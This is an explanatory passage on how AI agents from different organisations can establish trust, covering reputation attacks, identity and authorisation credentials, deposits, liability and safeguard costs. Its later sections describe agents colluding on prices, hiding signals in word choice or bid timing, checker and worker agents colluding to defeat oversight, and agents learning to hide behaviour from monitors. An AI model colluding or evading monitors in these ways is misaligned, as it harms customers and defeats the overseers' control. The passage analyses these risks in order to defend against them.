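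Discounting reports from strangers stops the easiest version of the attack, but a patient attacker can have its false identities report accurately for a while and lie later. Some newer systems therefore look at who has paid or vouched for whom. *AgentValve* (2026) gives every link between two agents a limited capacity, which represents how much one is willing to trust the other. Suppose a thousand false agents all vouch for each other, but honest agents have extended them only three links worth 10 units each. Honest agents can lose at most 30 units to the group, however active it looks, because all trust in it has to pass through those three links.

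*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from a record of real payments, following paths from a buyer through sellers and buyers it already has reason to trust. The study used 66 million payments between agents, worth $6.1 million, and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. To manipulate the ratings, an attacker had to spend 20 per cent as much as those buyers had spent in total. This made the ratings about 23 times as hard to manipulate as ratings based on similar buyers' choices. The sums may still be small, since the average payment was about 9 cents. Systems like these also favour agents that are already well connected.

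A patient cheat can earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just in time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can also build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

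Weighting past deals by their value makes it harder for a partner to earn trust on small deals and then cheat on a large one. Suppose a partner has 20 clean deals of 1 unit each. Counted equally, they give a score of 95 per cent. If the first agent is considering a 10-unit deal and counts each small one as a tenth of a deal, the score is 75 per cent, and the agent can still go ahead. For a 100-unit deal, each small one counts as a hundredth, the score falls to 55 per cent, and the agent should refuse. A partner could still build up a record of large deals before a larger fraud, but this takes more time and money.

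In the last attack, someone takes over an agent and keeps its record and name. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a company that uses an agent to choose suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its name and web address, and nudges it towards the supplier's own products. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to a standard meant to prevent this, but the danger is real because each agent's identity in ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can sell.

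*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes identifying an agent by a single signed credential that covers its developer, its code, its operator and the context in which it runs. It is hard to decide what should happen to the agent's record when one of these changes. If every new version started with an empty record, honest firms would lose their reputation several times a year, but if the old record always carried over, buyers would trust a new model because of what an old one had done. Keeping separate records for the operator and the model seems a reasonable compromise, but it would miss a change of instructions, which was enough to make one model cheat in more than half its sales in the simulated second-hand markets.

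### Who runs an agent and what it may agree to

A credential that shows who operates an agent does not show what the agent may agree to. For that, a counterparty needs something like a power of attorney. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The seller could have confirmed whose agent it was dealing with and still made a deal that the buyer had not authorised.

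Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, starts from the principle that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." On this view, the second agent's promise to return 15 units does not by itself bind its organisation, so the first agent needs evidence that the organisation has promised too. Burgess adds that whoever relies on a promise is responsible for planning for its failure, for example by finding another supplier. This is sound engineering advice but would be a poor rule of liability, because people who break promises could blame the people they harmed for relying on them.

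Several proposals try to supply both kinds of evidence. A draft on the website of the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, separates identity and authorisation from attestation, evidence and trust, which people often confuse with them. Another draft there, IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), lets agents make payments and pass authority to one another only after they have verified their identity. One way to do this is to show that the agent's organisation controls the web domain it claims. This links the agent to an organisation, but a fraudulent company can also control a domain.

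*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) deals more directly with authority. It would give each agent a cryptographic identity, a trust score with five components and a spending limit based on its past behaviour. Such a limit would have stopped the server purchase only if the agent had to check the limit again when paying. All three documents are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards.

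Payment companies have moved faster. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and shows the merchant and both banks that an agent, not the cardholder, made them. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at about the same time. Reid and colleagues list these services among agents in open environments, but a card network has its own rules and dispute procedures, so two strangers who trade through one are partly under a shared agreement, even if they met on the open internet.

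Agent Name Service, the standard that GoDaddy contributed to, is meant to show who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether its owner has changed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity also include its permitted tasks and its authority over a wallet. A single credential would then cover both who the agent is and what it may do. A thief would gain more by stealing that credential, so an organisation would need a quick way to cancel it.

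### Designing the deal between the two organisations

Suppose the two organisations have never dealt with each other and their agents meet on the open internet, where the second promises the usual 15 units in return for the first's 10. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares protocols that rely on proofs, stakes, reputation or constraints, among other things. The deal needs some of each, because each protects against a different failure.

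The first agent should begin by checking which organisation operates the second agent and whether that organisation has authorised it to promise 15 units. These facts are easy to check, and everything else depends on them. The first agent should check the authorisation again just before it pays. Both agents should also send a short statement of the terms in a fixed format. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations can use a word such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently, and neither agent will notice until something goes wrong. The first organisation should give its agent access only to the 10 units.

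The next task is to make the most damaging breaches unprofitable. If the 30 units arrive as digital money, a short program can pay out both shares. If the second organisation owes work instead, it can put down a deposit that it loses if the first organisation proves a breach. Let q be the chance that the first organisation can prove one. The second organisation would gain 15 units by cheating, so the deposit has to be at least 15/q. A deposit of 20 units is enough only if q is at least 75 per cent.

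Legal liability can replace part of the deposit, which frees money for other uses. Suppose the second organisation deposits 10 units. If it cheated, it would have a 75 per cent chance of losing the deposit and a 50 per cent chance of having to pay 15 units in damages. Its expected penalty would be 7.5 plus 7.5, or 15 units, just enough to cancel the gain from cheating. But liability works only against an organisation that the first can identify and sue, and that still has money to pay the damages after the judgment.

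A deposit also has to back only one deal. If the second organisation shows the same 20 units to five partners at once, each may feel safe, but the organisation gains 75 units and loses 20 if it cheats all five. *AgentValve* raises a similar problem for trust links, where simultaneous payments can exceed the capacity they share. The remedy is to reserve part of the capacity for each payment before making it. Reservations need a time limit, or somebody could block honest trade by starting deals and never finishing them.

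Reputation is most useful for conduct that people can recognise afterwards but could not have written into a contract, such as working hard and reporting problems early. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats reputation as a public history and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task. That distinction fits this case well, because a partner's record might be good enough for a 10-unit project but not for one that involves customer data. Since the two have no history, a smaller first project would also make sense, though a good result in it would prove little about a larger one.

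Even with these safeguards, the first organisation still has to trust the second not to exploit situations that nobody foresaw. It also relies on whoever runs the registry, holds the deposit and judges disputes, and on its own agent to report accurately what happened. It can reduce the damage by dividing the project between two partners, as Burgess advises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of doing its part, independently of the other, the chance of losing everything falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

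### What it costs to check everything

Adding a safeguard can cost more than it saves, because later safeguards usually prevent fewer losses. The invented figures below illustrate this. The first agent gets back 15 units if the second pays and nothing otherwise. For simplicity, the deposit only deters cheating and does not compensate the first organisation.

| Safeguards | Chance of payment | Cost of safeguards | Expected gain |
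|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | −1.0 |
| Identity and authority checks | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Those checks and a deposit | 90% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| All of these and a full inspection | 98% | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Without safeguards, the first agent should refuse the deal, but the checks and the deposit together make it worthwhile. The full inspection prevents most of the remaining breaches but costs 2 units and saves only 1.2. In a deal ten times the size, the same inspection would save 12 units, and the first organisation should pay for it.

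Human review is the hardest safeguard to scale up. If an organisation's agents make 10,000 deals a day and a person needs two minutes to review each, it needs about 42 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If only the largest 1 per cent are reviewed, one person can do it in a morning. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring approval above a certain value, and accept that this slows deals down. An agent could avoid that limit by splitting a large purchase into small ones, so the limit should apply to the agent's total spending with each partner.

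Narrowing an agent's powers has a less visible drawback. If an agent can only answer from an approved list, nobody can talk it into a bad deal, but it also can't find a good one. This matters little for routine customer questions, but it would remove most of the reason for using an agent on a joint project lasting months.

### When trust between agents harms other people

The main objection to helping agents trust each other is that they may use that trust against everybody else. Two sellers that want to keep prices high face much the same problem as the two organisations. Suppose they can split a profit of 30 units equally in each period by charging a high price. Either could take all 30 once by undercutting the other, after which competition would leave both with nothing. Each keeps to the high price if δ is at least 1/2, the same condition that keeps the second agent honest in the repeated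 trust game. Anything that helps agents keep agreements, such as reliable records, deposits or programs that others can read, can also help sustain a cartel.

The sellers may not even need an agreement. Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In places with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the algorithms had no way to send each other messages. Language-model agents, which the petrol stations did not use, have also settled on high prices in simulations. Agents that can talk could also coordinate in other ways, for example by hiding signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids.

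Collusion could also defeat oversight inside one organisation. Suppose a company has one agent check another's work before paying for it. If both agents earn a better score for every approved job, the checker has a reason to overlook mistakes, and the worker has a reason to help the checker in return. The company should reward the checker for finding errors and avoid giving the two agents a continuing relationship that either would want to protect.

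Most failures of trust hurt an organisation that deployed one of the agents, so it has a reason to prevent them. But collusion usually benefits the deploying organisations, so customers cannot expect those organisations to look for it. Reid and colleagues suggest that shared agreements require members to monitor their agents and give the results to the marketplace, which can watch for prices that rise together and suspend the sellers involved. They warn against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, since the agents may only learn to hide what they are doing.

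None of this makes it a mistake to help agents trust each other. Contract law also helps firms cooperate, and most countries manage the danger of collusion by having courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. A marketplace or escrow service for agents could likewise refuse to hold deposits for such agreements. This could not catch hidden ones, but it would deprive cartels of the strongest tools for making members comply.

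### Markets, protocols and institutions

Nobody can make that refusal in a protocol that anyone can use without permission. Ethereum presents ERC-8004 as a way for agents to deal with each other "without pre-existing trust". Developers can choose how much security they want according to the value at risk, from reviews for ordering a pizza to cryptographic proofs or staked money for a medical diagnosis. This is sensible for the two parties, but the value they have at risk is a poor guide to the harm they could do to others. Two colluding sellers, for example, would willingly choose the highest level of security.

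The standard has also not yet given the parties themselves the protection it promises. It calls for a registry of independent checks of agents' work, but by May 2026 Xiong and colleagues had found no working copy of it on the main networks. In practice, agents had only the reviews. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, though broadly favourable to blockchain payments, concludes that their purpose is not "to make trust unnecessary". They can link a payment or a delivery receipt to an account, but someone still has to judge how much that evidence is worth.

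Market competition could help get agents to keep their word, by rewarding those that do with more business and higher prices. This is why Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, think markets are a promising way to coordinate very large numbers of agents. But they argue that these markets, like markets among people, need suitable institutions to work. They also worry about fairness, because the more capable agent tends to get the better deal, and people who can pay for better agents could keep increasing their advantage.

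They propose building reputation from signed credentials. A marketplace might certify that a seller had completed a hundred deals, and a buyer's agent could check the signature, though the buyer would still have to trust the marketplace. Where false identities are the main danger, they suggest requiring proof that a different person is behind each account. One existing scheme scans people's irises, so such proof may require people to give up a lot of privacy. It would also do little to stop a company from paying a thousand people to let it use their identities.

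Tomašev and colleagues recommend common standards so that agents from different developers can find and deal with each other. Sine shares their concern that each large vendor will otherwise build a separate system, as do Reid and colleagues. Tomašev and colleagues also propose several tiers of oversight. Automated monitors would watch transactions as they happen and freeze suspicious ones, and only the hardest or most important cases would reach a person. This would solve the problem of the 42 reviewers, but it would make the automated monitors an obvious target for collusion.

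One proposal on liability is to treat a group of agents that act together as a single accountable body, much as the law treats a company. Nobody would then have to work out which agent caused a loss, but it would be hard to decide who pays when the agents belong to different organisations. If each organisation were liable for the whole loss, it would have a strong reason to check its partners, but an honest organisation might have to pay for a dishonest partner that had gone bankrupt. A better rule might make each organisation liable for its own agent where the records show what happened, and divide the loss among them only where the records do not.

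They also recommend trying these ideas in small, supervised markets before relying on them widely, for example by letting agents manage a university's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A separate currency for the agents could help contain a crash. Such trials would need some participants who try to cheat, as ARIA plans to have in its Arena, because a trial with only honest agents would not properly test a reputation system.
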